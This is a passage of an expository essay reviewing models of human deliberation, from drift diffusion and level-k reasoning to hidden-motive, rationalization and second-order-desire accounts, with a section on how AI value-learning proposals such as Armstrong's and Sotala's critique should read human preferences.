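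In *The Drift Diffusion Model*, Krajbich (2026) traces the idea to a statistical procedure that Abraham Wald published in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses using noisy data. Under reasonable assumptions, the procedure reaches a given accuracy in the least time on average. When psychologists applied it to people, they found that mistakes were typically slower than correct choices, whereas the basic model predicts that both take equally long.

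In 1978, Roger Ratcliff explained how mistakes could be slower than correct choices by letting the drift vary from one choice to the next. Suppose half of a person's choices are easy, with a drift of 1, and half are toss-ups, with a drift of 0. With thresholds at ±1, the easy choices take 0.76 units of time on average and the toss-ups take 1. Most mistakes happen on the toss-ups, so mistakes average 0.95 units and correct choices 0.85.

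Ratcliff's diffusion model can also include an initial leaning towards one option and a "non-decision time" for looking at the options and making the movement. Researchers have since used accumulation to interpret brain activity before a movement, and response times as clues to what another person prefers. Krajbich points out that the model is a counterpoint to theories in which people handle complex decisions with algorithms or rules of thumb. It is therefore an alternative to the search view as well as a way to add response times to it.

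### Decision field theory

The diffusion model leaves the source of the drift unspecified. *Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) attributes the drift in choices under uncertainty to a person's shifting attention. At each moment she attends to one aspect and compares the options on it, and her preferences move towards whichever does better. She may waver several times before one preference reaches the threshold. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) calls this accumulation "deliberation".

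An example from Busemeyer and Diederich can be applied to the fork. The lake path scores 5 for scenery and 1 for food, and the village path scores 1 for scenery and 5 for food. The walker attends to scenery 60% of the time and to food 40%. With a threshold of 1, the theory predicts that she chooses the lake 58% of the time, after 0.99 time units on average. With a threshold of 2.5, it predicts 69% and 5.94 units.

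The theory also handles the near-duplicate options that cause problems for the Boltzmann rule. If a second lake path scores 4.9 for scenery and 1.1 for food, and the threshold stays at 1, the walker chooses the original lake path 31% of the time, the new one 29%, and the village 40%. The new path takes most of its share from the old one, and the village loses only two percentage points. This happens because the two lake paths gain together whenever she thinks about scenery, and so compete with each other, while the village gains alone when she thinks about food.

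This describes deliberation more fully than a single drift does, since the walker considers different things at different times. But the order in which she considers them is random. In the simplest version, what she attends to next doesn't depend on what she is attending to now. In Adele Diederich's version it does, but only through fixed probabilities. Neither version represents a thought such as "the lake is lovely, but it takes three hours, so when does the sun set?", in which one consideration leads to another because of what it means.

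### Steps of reasoning in games

In games, modellers count something closer to a step in an argument. Suppose each person in a large group chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33.3. If everyone else has worked that out, the best guess is about 22.2. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Everyone choosing 0 is the only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone.

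Level-k models assume that people take only a limited number of steps in reasoning about what others will do. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and often chooses at random. A level-1 player responds as if everyone else were at level 0, a level-2 player as if everyone else were at level 1, and so on. When Rosemarie Nagel ran a guessing game in 1995, guesses clustered around particular numbers, which many researchers took as a sign that people reason in steps.

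A level-2 player in this model overlooks the people who don't think at all. The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, corrects this by having players respond to a mixture of everyone below them. It assumes that the number of reasoning steps people take follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts whose shape depends only on its average. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them but assume that everyone else takes fewer steps than they do.

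If the average is 1.5 steps, there are 1.5 one-step players for every random player. A two-step player therefore expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33.3. That gives a combined average of 40, so the two-step player guesses two-thirds of 40, or 26.7. A three-step player guesses 23.9. The average guess across all players is about 33.5, so the winning guess is about 22, and someone who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose by a wide margin.

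Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. In other experiments, too, most people play as if they had taken only a few steps. The number is useful for prediction, but it isn't necessarily a limit on what people can work out. In this game, a player who understood the entire argument but guessed 22 because she expected others to stop early would look like an ordinary level-2 player.

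### Incentives and opponents

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) propose that depth of reasoning varies with the stakes, which means it is not a fixed trait. In their model, people take another step of reasoning whenever its value is at least its cost. The cost reflects a person's ability, and the value depends on the payoffs. They offer this as a description of behaviour and do not assume that anyone consciously does the calculation.

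They tested it on 120 students in Barcelona, using a game adapted from one by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and each player gets 10 extra if they tie. Someone who ignores the opponent chooses 20. One step of reasoning leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on.

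When Alaoui and Penta raised the bonus from 20 tokens (one euro) to 80 (four euros), choices shifted downwards in every comparison. The most common choices had mostly been 19 and 18, and they became 18 and 17.

A larger bonus can change a player's best choice even if she thinks no harder than before, so the result doesn't by itself show that players thought harder for more money. Suppose she expects half of her opponents to choose 19, 40% to choose 20, and the rest to choose 15. With the small bonus, 19 earns her 32 tokens on average and 18 earns 28. With the large bonus, 19 earns 56 and 18 earns 58, so she would switch from 19 to 18 with the same beliefs about her opponents.

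The researchers divided players by subject of study or by test score to vary what they believed about their opponents. Science students and high scorers chose 17.3 on average against their own group and 17.7 against humanities students or low scorers, but the evidence for that difference is weak. They chose 18.0 against a number that someone in the other group had picked when playing a member of that same group, and this difference from 17.3 is much clearer. Humanities students and low scorers chose about 16.9 whoever they faced.

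These averages suggest that the second group reasoned more deeply than the first. However, its average with the large bonus fell to about 15.6, close to the 15.5 expected from choosing at random between 11 and 20. The clustering at 18 and 17 is better evidence of reasoning than the average. Later work gives another reason not to treat a low number as a sign of ability. Acikgoz, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game differs between financial professionals and students*, found that financial professionals chose lower numbers than students, although the two groups scored similarly on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle. Students with higher scores tended to choose larger numbers.

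Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, tried to separate what people understand from what they expect of others. A player might understand five steps but play as if she had taken three, because she expects her opponent to take two. Alaoui and Penta taught some players the logic of the game and then had them play against opponents who had not had the lesson. If a player had stopped at three steps only because of her expectations, the lesson should not change her play. It did change the play of a large fraction of players, at least against opponents they regarded as more sophisticated, so their own understanding had limited how many steps they took.

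For many others, expectations seem to matter more. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, used a different test and concluded that limited ability to reason about others' reasoning did not cause departures from the standard theory in at least 60% of their subjects. A model with one number for depth would not distinguish a player who can't reason further from one who sees no point in doing so.

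### Machine-learned models of strategic choice

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested the compressed view on a much larger scale. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games, each with two players and two options per player. Players got no feedback between games, so their choices reflect how people approach a game they haven't played before.

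The researchers trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, and used it as an upper benchmark. A model's "completeness" is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieves. The Nash equilibrium reached only 22%. Although it uses only a few numbers, a model with one step of reasoning, a β-like number for reliability and an aversion to risk reached 82%.

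Depth and reliability are hard to tell apart in a single game. Suppose option A pays you 17 if your opponent chooses C and 30 if she chooses D, while B pays you 34 if she chooses C and 15 if she chooses D. If she chooses C, she gets 20 when you choose A and 2 when you choose B. If she chooses D, she gets 7 or 2. A one-step player treats C and D as equally likely, so B looks better by only 1 on average, and with a β of 0.2 that player chooses B 55% of the time. A two-step player with the same β realises that C is better for the opponent, which makes B much more attractive, and chooses B 88% of the time. But a two-step player with a β of about 0.055 also chooses B 55% of the time. Shallow reasoning can be separated from unreliable reasoning only by observing choices in a variety of games.

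Zhu and colleagues then let a network set the model's numbers separately for each game. Completeness rose to 96% when everyone was fixed at two steps and only players' reliability and their beliefs about the opponent's reliability could vary. It rose to 97% when the number of steps could vary too. As far as this model could measure, games differed mainly in how well people acted on their reasoning.

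People chose less reliably and took longer in more complex games, such as those that required difficult trade-offs between options. Longer thinking went with a lower β in these games because the problems were harder, whereas in Ortega and Stocker's experiment, more time for the same puzzle went with a higher β. A modeller who read β as the amount of deliberation would wrongly conclude that people deliberated less in the complex games. Response time is only a rough guide to difficulty, however, since its correlation with the complexity measure was 0.21.

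The 97% is a share of what the network could predict about the average choice in each game. It does not mean the model captures 97% of anyone's reasoning. The study did not look at differences between individual players, and two groups who chose B equally often for different reasons would produce the same data point.

### Limited processing capacity

In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) also centre their economic model on a single limit, the number of facts a person can combine at once, but the model still represents the facts she reasons about. They deliberately take no position on whether the processing is conscious, so the model could describe either deliberation or unconscious processing.

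In the main example, Mr. Green has to decide whether to sell an asset this year or next. He owes the larger of two taxes, and he knows the rules of both, his income in each year and his profit on the asset. His total tax would be $160,000 if he sells this year and $155,000 if he waits. He has all the information he needs, but he has to combine five facts to find the answer. He can do this in stages, replacing several facts with one conclusion each time. Or he may notice that the rate on the profit is 15% in both years, conclude that the timing doesn't matter, sell this year and pay $5,000 more in tax.

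In this model, Mr. Green's errors have a direction that depends on the problem, whereas a noise parameter would make them random. If the benefit of selling early is easy to see and the drawback takes several facts to work out, he will tend to sell too early. An early interpretation can also shape what a person concludes from later facts, so two people with the same capacity and information can disagree. A number isn't enough to explain their disagreement, because the model has to represent which facts each person combined and in what order.

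### One number, several causes

The plainest objection to measuring deliberation by time is that slowness has many causes. Three walkers might each take about three time units at the fork. One is careful, one likes the two places equally, and one spends most of the time watching a bird. An accumulation model with noise of 1 could describe them as follows:

| Walker | Drift | Thresholds | Non-decision time | Average total time | Goes left |
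|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | ±2 | 0 | 3.05 | 88% |
| Close call | 0 | ±1.75 | 0 | 3.06 | 50% |
| Distracted | 0.5 | ±1 | 2.13 | 3.05 | 73% |

Nobody could tell which walker it was from one slow turn, but the modeller could from many turns, because the walkers differ in their choices and in the spread of their times. The objection therefore applies to anyone who infers thought from a single pause, but much less to a model fitted to a long record.

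Even with a long record, the model can wrongly count some thinking as non-decision time. If the distracted walker had instead spent those 2.13 units recalling where each path leads, and then compared the paths as before, the model would fit equally well. Its non-decision time would still include her recollection, along with looking at the signpost and lifting a foot.

A modeller can't count a player's reasoning steps from a guess without knowing where the player started. Suppose two people in the guessing game each take exactly two level-k steps. One assumes that thoughtless players average 50, and guesses 22.2. The other expects thoughtless players to say 100, and guesses 44.4. A modeller who assumes that everyone starts from 50 would credit the second person with less than one step. The same modeller would credit someone who takes two steps from 75, and guesses 33.3, with only one. Alaoui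 and Penta chose their game partly for this reason, since 20 is the natural starting point for someone who ignores the opponent.

### Putting the content into the values

Modellers reasonably reply that content belongs in the values that go into the model. Krajbich notes that the drift can combine many attributes of the options, with weights that shift with a person's attention. If the walker is thinking about the sunset, the sunset should affect how much she values each path, and the accumulation then works as before.

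Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, did this with data from 554 young people, who played a game much like the one in Economides and colleagues' training experiment. Their model gives each opening choice two values, one from working out where it leads and one from past rewards. A weight, w, sets how much the first value counts relative to the second, and the drift depends on the difference between the options' weighted values. If looking ahead favours the lake by 1 and past rewards favour the village by 0.5, a walker with a w of 0.8 has a net difference of 0.7 towards the lake, while one with a w of 0.2 has a net difference of 0.2 towards the village. Estimates of w were considerably more stable when they were based on response times as well as choices.

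So accumulation is compatible with reasoning, but the reasoning about consequences happens before accumulation starts. Some other process has to work out that the lake trip takes three hours and the sun sets in two, and a goal tree could do this. This seems the right way to combine the two views, but it means giving up the claim that a few numbers can capture the reasoning, because a drift of 0.5 doesn't determine whether the walker would change her mind if the café closed.

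Experiments can partly settle how much content the values need. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, Lee and Hare (2023) had 107 people rate snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, and then choose between pairs. The difference in overall appeal predicted choices about as well as the differences in pleasure and nutrition did, so for predicting choices alone, one number was nearly enough. But a chocolate bar and an apple can have similar overall ratings for very different reasons, and such differences helped explain how people chose beyond what the overall ratings could explain.

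The reply is weakest when thinking changes the problem. According to *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, the diffusion model's central assumptions include that the decision happens in a single stage and that the parameters stay constant throughout. These assumptions are reasonable for judging whether a string of letters is a word. They fit less well when the walker, halfway through comparing the lake with the village, realises that she could buy food in the village today and take it to the lake tomorrow. A modeller could add that plan as a third option afterwards, but a model of drift between the original two options would not have predicted that she would think of it.

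## The view that conscious choice is secondary

Suppose the walker does think of buying food in the village first, and goes right. People who hold the third view accept that she had this thought and believed it, but doubt that it had much effect on which way she went. Something she was unaware of may already have turned her towards the village, and the plan about food may only have been how she explained the turn to herself afterwards.

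### The player and the character

The writer Sarah Constantin set out the player–character model in a 2018 essay and credits the idea to Andrew Rettek. The model borrows from games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which someone designs a character with certain strengths and weaknesses and then has to work within them. In the model, the player is a hidden process, shaped by evolution, that responds to what has worked in a person's life so far. Early on, it develops some skills at the expense of others, which produces what we experience as personality. It also determines what a person notices, enjoys and fears. The character is the self that has these experiences and sincerely acts on them. The player's "strategy" is partly a metaphor, since Constantin holds that the player has no feelings.

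If a chore doesn't matter to the strategy, the character forgets it, and may sincerely protest that she did care about it. If an alliance with someone would be useful, she finds that she likes them. Constantin also gives the example of a baby who wants to nurse at night. Frequent nursing makes the mother less likely to conceive, and when food was scarce, a new sibling would have been a serious competitor. The baby wants to nurse because it misses its mother, with no thought of preventing a sibling.

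The player–character model makes a testable prediction about the walker at the fork. Suppose her friends swim at the lake, and the hidden aim is to spend time with them. She doesn't know about this aim, finds the lake beautiful, and says she goes for the view. If the view is the real cause, she should keep going left to the lake even when her friends start meeting in the village instead. The model predicts that the lake will gradually seem duller to her and that she will discover things to like about the village. In this model, her feelings are still among the causes of her turn, because the player influences her choices through them. Her stated reason is an output and is not needed to predict her turns.

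It is less clear where the player is. The baby's brain doesn't need to calculate the odds of a sibling, because natural selection did the equivalent over many generations by favouring babies who wanted to nurse. Some readers of the essay therefore place much of the player outside the brain. They add that a political party can work in a similar way by promoting people who honestly believe whatever is popular. Another reader objected that genes probably can't carry enough information to give a brain one master strategy. Genes could produce simpler drives, such as one for social status, which would sometimes conflict.

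The model also risks being unfalsifiable, because if self-defeating behaviour counts as a strategy too, no behaviour could be evidence against the model. The example of the friends avoids this problem only because it specifies the hidden aim in advance. A modeller who chose the aim after seeing which way she turned would be reasoning circularly, like an observer who calls her cautious because she went right.

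Constantin still leaves the character some influence. A man who is afraid of dogs can work out that his fear no longer makes sense, arrange to meet a series of friendly dogs, and become less afraid. His reasoning changes his later choices by changing his experiences. A model fitted to only a week of his behaviour would not capture this effect.

### Motives people hide from themselves

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson are more specific about the hidden motives. People compete for status, allies and mates, but they also benefit from seeming generous and fair. Someone who is aware of a selfish motive may reveal it, so being unaware can help. Simler and Hanson compare the conscious self to a press secretary, who explains the president's decisions to the public but didn't make them and sometimes doesn't know the real reasons for them.

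Much of the book is about behaviour that a hidden motive explains better than the official one. For example, people say they give to charity to help. If so, they should give more when a gift does more good. But in one well-known study, people were willing to pay about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Donors also tend to give more when other people can see them. Simler and Hanson conclude that donors give partly to gain a reputation for kindness.

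The bird example is fairly weak evidence of hidden motives, because someone who sincerely cares about birds may be unable to picture the difference between 20,000 and 200,000 of them. The effect of an audience is better evidence, though some donors know that they like to be seen giving, so their motive isn't hidden. Either way, a model of giving needs to include who is watching. If Simler and Hanson are right, a modeller should also expect people to give different listeners different reasons for the same choice.

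### Judgement first, argument after

Both of these accounts involve a hidden aim. The social intuitionist model of moral judgement in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) requires only a fast process whose workings people can't observe. A moral intuition is a sudden conscious sense that something is good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and has steps. In this model, intuition usually produces the judgement, and reasoning comes afterwards, if at all.

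Haidt begins with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the siblings suffered emotionally, although the story makes clear they didn't. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues call this being "morally dumbfounded".

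An argument between two friends shows how the parts of the model work together. Ann hears what Robert did, immediately feels that it was wrong, and then finds arguments to support that judgement. She puts them to Ben. If they change his mind, they do so mainly by giving him a new intuition, for instance by making him picture the person Robert hurt. Ben may also come to agree simply because Ann is his friend. When he replies, the same process runs from him to Ann. Ann could also change her own mind in private, either by following an argument against her first feeling or by imagining herself in Robert's place. Haidt thinks this happens but is rare, except perhaps among philosophers.

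Haidt argues that earlier researchers may have confused cause and effect in moral judgement. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception. Researchers had concluded that the belief causes the opposition, but people could just as well adopt the belief because they oppose abortion. To find out which comes first in other cases, Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked Americans and Brazilians in 1993 about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, but they usually condemned the acts. How much watching an act would bother them predicted their judgement better than whether they saw any harm in it.

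These stories show that people can keep a judgement without having reasons for it. They are less informative about ordinary cases, because the researchers wrote them so that the usual reasons wouldn't apply. Someone who condemns a driver for hitting a cyclist may well relent on learning that the brakes had failed, and here a reason seems to have changed the judgement. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative to be tested. He also warns that interviews can overstate the role of reasoning, because a researcher who challenges every answer forces people to reason more than they normally would.

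In this model, a person's reasons are mostly outputs of their own judgement. When the model covers two people, each person's reasons are also inputs to the other's judgement. If the walker feels that she ought to visit her grandmother in the village, her arguments have little effect on her own judgement, but they may persuade a companion who had wanted to swim. A model of the pair therefore has to include her arguments, though a model of the walker alone could omit them.

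### Reasons made up on the spot

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that there are no hidden beliefs, desires or plans beneath conscious thought. In his account, the brain works on one problem of interpretation at a time. A person is aware of the answer but not of the process that produced it, and that process isn't a second mind with its own aims. Chater therefore rejects unconscious thought theory's claim that people keep solving a problem unconsciously while they attend to something else.

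Chater compares explaining oneself to explaining a character in a novel. Readers can argue about why Anna Karenina threw herself under a train, but there are no further facts about her to discover, because Tolstoy made her up. Chater thinks when real people explain what they did, they also invent an interpretation. His evidence includes choice-blindness experiments, in which people defend choices they never made.

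Chater argues that people can improvise and still be consistent because they draw on memories of what they thought and did before, much as judges follow precedent. For example, a walker who went left last week and said it was for the view now has a precedent for going left and for caring about views. On this account, the reason she gave was a product of her first choice, but it still influences her next one.

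Constantin, Simler and Hanson would expect a steady aim behind a person's shifting explanations, but Chater wouldn't. Observing the walker as her friends moved between the lake and the village could help to distinguish these views. If she has a hidden aim of being with them, she should turn toward wherever they are, whatever reasons she gives and even when she isn't thinking of them. If Chater is right, her choice should depend on what she did before and on what comes to mind at the fork, such as the lake if the signpost has a picture of it. Haidt's position is somewhere in between, since upbringing and culture can make intuitions stable without making them part of a strategy.

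Chater's claim is easier to accept when people are explaining themselves than when they act on something they learned long ago and never put into words. A walker might avoid a path because she once slipped there, even though she has forgotten the fall. Chater could call this a memory trace and deny that it is a belief or a desire, but then much of his disagreement with the others is about terminology. The disagreement still matters to a modeller, because someone who believes in hidden aims will try to estimate them, while someone who agrees with Chater will treat a fitted preference as a summary of past improvisations and expect that it may change when the question changes.

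### What a stated reason is worth

Treating a reason as an output doesn't make it useless as evidence. Suppose half of the people who turn left go for the view and half go because their friends are there. One of them says that she went for the view. If everyone who turns left says this, it gives an observer no information, and the probability that she went for the view stays at 50%. If 90% of the view-lovers say it and only 30% of the others do, the probability rises to

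(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The value of a person's stated reason for a choice depends on how often people with a different motive would give the same reason. Since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's work in the 1970s, psychologists have studied how well people report their reasons. A modeller who doubts that stated reasons cause choices can still record the reasons, with an estimate of how reliable they are.

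To find out whether a person's stated reason caused her choice, an observer has to change what the reason refers to and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a walker says she went left for the view of the lake. If she still goes left when fog hides the lake, the view probably didn't decide her choice, even if she was sincere.

### Why people rationalize

If reasons usually come after the act, it is puzzling that people produce them, and more puzzling that they believe them. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People came to like a destination more if they thought they had chosen it. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that this apparently foolish tendency is useful on the whole.

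Cushman starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms often produce good behaviour without reasoning. Evolution, reward and culture have shaped them, so they contain information about what works. But planning needs beliefs and desires, so it can't use information that exists only as a tendency to act. Rationalization makes the information available to planning, because the person infers beliefs and desires from the act and adopts them. An infant who draws back from a drop by instinct might come to believe that heights are dangerous. That belief didn't cause the infant to draw back, but it is true, and the child can use it later when deciding whether to climb a tree.

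Cushman also discusses a norm in Fiji that pregnant and nursing women avoid certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially dangerous to infants, but the women follow the norm without knowing exactly why. A mother who concluded from her own behaviour that the seafood must be dangerous could then work out, for example, that she shouldn't feed it to a baby or to someone who is ill.

Habits are a harder case, because the experience that trained the habit should also have taught the person the relevant facts. Cushman replies that people may forget the facts but keep the habit. For example, someone can remember liking a restaurant but not what they ate there. People may also never have noticed the facts.

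Rationalization could also produce nonsense. A woman who recoils from a snake might conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, and either belief would explain her reaction. Her knowledge of animals makes the second belief absurd. Combining prior knowledge with how well each belief explains the action is Bayes' rule again, and Cushman compares the process to inverse planning. But an observer inferring someone's goals wants the true cause, whereas a person who rationalizes can benefit from inferring a false one.

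Cushman's account partly agrees with both Chater's and Constantin's. He thinks, like Chater, that people construct their reasons rather than uncover hidden ones, but he agrees with Constantin that the behaviour often had a good design that the person didn't know about. He also cites evidence that the new preferences are real. After choosing between two items of similar value, people rate the chosen one more highly and choose it more often in the future.

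The argument works only if the original behaviour was sensible. If someone who wants cookies from the kitchen wanders into the living room by mistake, and then decides that they never wanted cookies, they have formed a false belief about themselves. Thomas and Sarnecka raise a different problem, arguing that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making a person's beliefs about the world less accurate. In an earlier experiment with Kyle Stanford, they found that people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if an accident had kept the parent away. The danger was the same in both cases, so people's moral judgement seems to have changed their factual belief, as Haidt proposed happens with abortion.

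Cushman's argument makes it important for modellers to record when a reason appears. Suppose the walker turns left out of habit and then tells herself that she did it because she likes the view. The next week she walks an extra mile for a better view. Her reason doesn't explain the first walk but does explain the second, so a model that omitted it as a rationalization would predict only the first.

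### What should a value-learning machine read?

AI safety researchers who want machines to learn and act on people's values must decide which of a person's many wishes and tendencies count as values. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents one proposal, in which the machine would do most of the work of inferring a person's preferences, but people would have to supply the right assumptions about what preferences are.

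Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison someone makes within their own mental picture of a situation. It is made along one dimension with everything else held constant, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Short hypothetical questions can bring out comparisons the person isn't currently making. As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* restates the method, the machine sorts these comparisons into levels and combines them from the top down. Preferences about one's own preferences are at the higher levels, so they can change how much the lower ones count. The result is a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible history of the world.

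A simplified version of the walker's choice shows how the levels interact. Her wish to swim favours the lake with a weight of 3, and her wish to be home before dark favours the village with a weight of 2, so she chooses the lake. But she also wants to be less reckless. If this doubles the weight of being home before dark to 4, she chooses the village.

Kaj Sotala objects that nearly everything in this procedure belongs to the character. Sotala sees conscious preferences, including preferences about preferences, as strategies that a deeper learning process has adopted because they seemed likely to be rewarding. For example, a person may want to be more generous because the learning process has learned that people admire generosity.

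Armstrong and Sotala disagree about Armstrong's example from a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes. When they first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, 90% said yes, and 73% then said yes to the question about communist journalists. Armstrong concludes that people's values on such matters are underdetermined. Sotala replies that the order of the questions affected only which strategy people adopted, not their values. A simpler explanation, which needs no hidden layer, is that people who had just claimed a freedom for their own side may have seen that it would be unfair to deny it to the other. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

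Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, broadly accepts the distinction between player and character but maps it onto parts of the brain. He identifies the character with the cortex, which learns a model of the world and plans with it, and the player with older structures that supply signals such as pain and fear. These structures can react to something that scuttles like a spider, but they have no concept of fairness or of a flourishing life. Byrnes therefore asks whether it is a mistake to build values from the character alone. He argues that which level counts is a normative choice people are free to make, and says that he, as a character, doesn't much care about the player's goals.

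Sotala answers with a deliberately silly example of a person who consciously wants there to be as much cheesecake as possible. This person generally feels unsafe, and part of their brain has come to associate cheesecake with safety, so it predicts that enough cheesecake would make them feel safe. A machine that acts only on the person's conscious values would fill the world with cheesecake. The person would feel no safer than before, and their elaborate theories about the importance of cheesecake would begin to sound unconvincing.

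The example shows convincingly that a machine can give people what they ask for and still fail them. It is less damaging to Byrnes's position, because the character consciously experiences the disappointment. Someone who cares only about the character would therefore still want the machine to predict the character's unhappiness in a world of cheesecake.

Armstrong's proposal also offers a partial answer. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine is supposed to count happiness and respect as what he wants and steer him away from the relationship. It could treat cheesecake and safety the same way if it discovered the connection between them. Armstrong allows some preferences to be subconscious, but short hypothetical questions seem unlikely to reveal this one.

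Another participant in the discussion thought the connection would be easier to find than Sotala's model implies. On this view, the idea that cheesecake brings safety is a prediction, part of what the person has learned about the world, and careful questioning could bring it out. The mind contains many predictive subsystems, some more conscious than others, so dividing it into one visible and one hidden layer is too crude. That would make the machine's task harder in a different way, because its questions could strengthen some subsystems at the expense of others and so partly create the preferences it was supposed to measure.

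Another reply is that a machine could learn to explain people's behaviour as people already do. People explain a trip to the shop by a conscious desire for milk, but when mild criticism devastates a colleague, they may look for a cause the colleague doesn't recognise, such as a parent who never praised them. The machine would likewise treat conscious desires as values wherever they give the simplest explanation of what someone does. This seems more promising than choosing one layer for every case. However, the machine would also learn people's mistakes about each other, and Cushman cites evidence that people attribute others' actions to goal-directed reasoning far more often than they should.

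Sotala also does not think that the machine could read the player's values instead. The player is a learning system that responds to rewards and has no concept of survival or the long-term future. If the machine took those rewards as the goal, the best plan might be to stimulate the brain's reward signals directly and ignore the rest of the person's life. Sotala suspects that human values belong to some mixture of the two levels, but admits being confused about how to describe it.

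### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have things, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The distinction doesn't depend on whether a desire is hidden. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Another addict, whom he calls a wanton, has the same craving and doesn't care whether he acts on it. Both may take the drug every day, so a model that learned only from their choices would assign them the same values.

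The unwilling addict is conscious of both desires, so the conflict isn't between a player and a character. Young children can be in a similar position. In one test, a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives whatever is on the other. Three-year-olds who know this rule still often point to the tray with five treats, and so get the two on the other tray. Their pointing doesn't reliably show what they want, but it can be explained without a hidden aim.

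Frankfurt's distinction suggests asking the cheesecake lover whether they want to keep this desire now that they know where it came from, a question that neither Byrnes nor Sotala focuses on. Someone who says no has given the machine a good reason to work on safety instead. But someone might say yes, just as people who first gave to charity to win approval may by now want to give even when nobody will find out. Sotala's earlier work allows for this. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises that work as holding that people come to value for its own sake what they first valued as a route to reward. Learning how a desire began therefore doesn't settle whether the person now values its object.

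Sotala could reply that the answer to the question is just one more strategy. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related difficulty in 1975. He argued that second-order desires are only desires, and asked why they should have any special authority over the others. One possible answer is that the cheesecake lover formed the second-order desire by thinking the matter over with better information. But that gives the desire authority only if thinking things over can do more than justify what a person already wanted.

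## The view that deliberate reasoning changes what people choose

Psychologists have run many experiments in which they change what people think and see whether those people then act differently. Such experiments directly test whether thinking does more than justify choices. People who hold the fourth view take the results to show that conscious reasoning is one of the causes of choice, and that a model should represent it separately from habit, feeling and noise.

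### Changing what people think

In 1874, the biologist Thomas Huxley compared conscious thought to the whistle on a steam engine, which reveals something about the activity inside but does nothing to move the train. Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011), in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, looked for experiments that would refute this comparison. They accepted a study only if the researchers had randomly assigned people to have different conscious thoughts and then measured actual behaviour rather than answers to hypothetical questions.

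Random assignment matters because a thought and a choice can have a common cause. If walkers who think about the sunset tend to go right, caution may cause both. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which walkers to remind about the sunset, both groups should be about equally cautious, so a clear difference in which way they turn would have to come from the reminder.

In one of the accepted studies, some people imagined having and using cable television, while others got the same information without imagining anything. Two to three months later, those who had imagined it were more likely to be subscribers. In another, researchers falsely told people that egg salad had made them ill as children. These people ate less egg salad that day and still avoided it four months later, but they ate other foods as usual.

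In other experiments, researchers made it harder for people to think. When people chose between chocolate cake and carrots, far more of them chose the cake if they had to keep other information in mind. In a similar experiment with chocolate and fruit, people's choices followed their conscious attitudes when they had one digit to remember and their unconscious attitudes when they had eight. If a memory task mainly interferes with conscious thought, as researchers usually assume, conscious thought must have been stopping some people from choosing chocolate.

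Baumeister and colleagues looked for positive examples and did not pool the results, so their review shows that conscious thoughts can change behaviour, but not how often or by how much. They also acknowledge that it offers little evidence on whether the same thoughts would have worked as well if they had been unconscious.

### Indirect and delayed effects

In nearly all of these experiments, some time passed between the thought and the behaviour. Baumeister and colleagues argue that conscious thought usually affects behaviour after a delay. It first changes a plan, a motive or a memory, and unconscious processes then help turn that change into action. They suspect that most, and perhaps all, behaviour comes from a mixture of conscious and unconscious processes, which is close to Hommel's view that almost every action is both willed and habitual.

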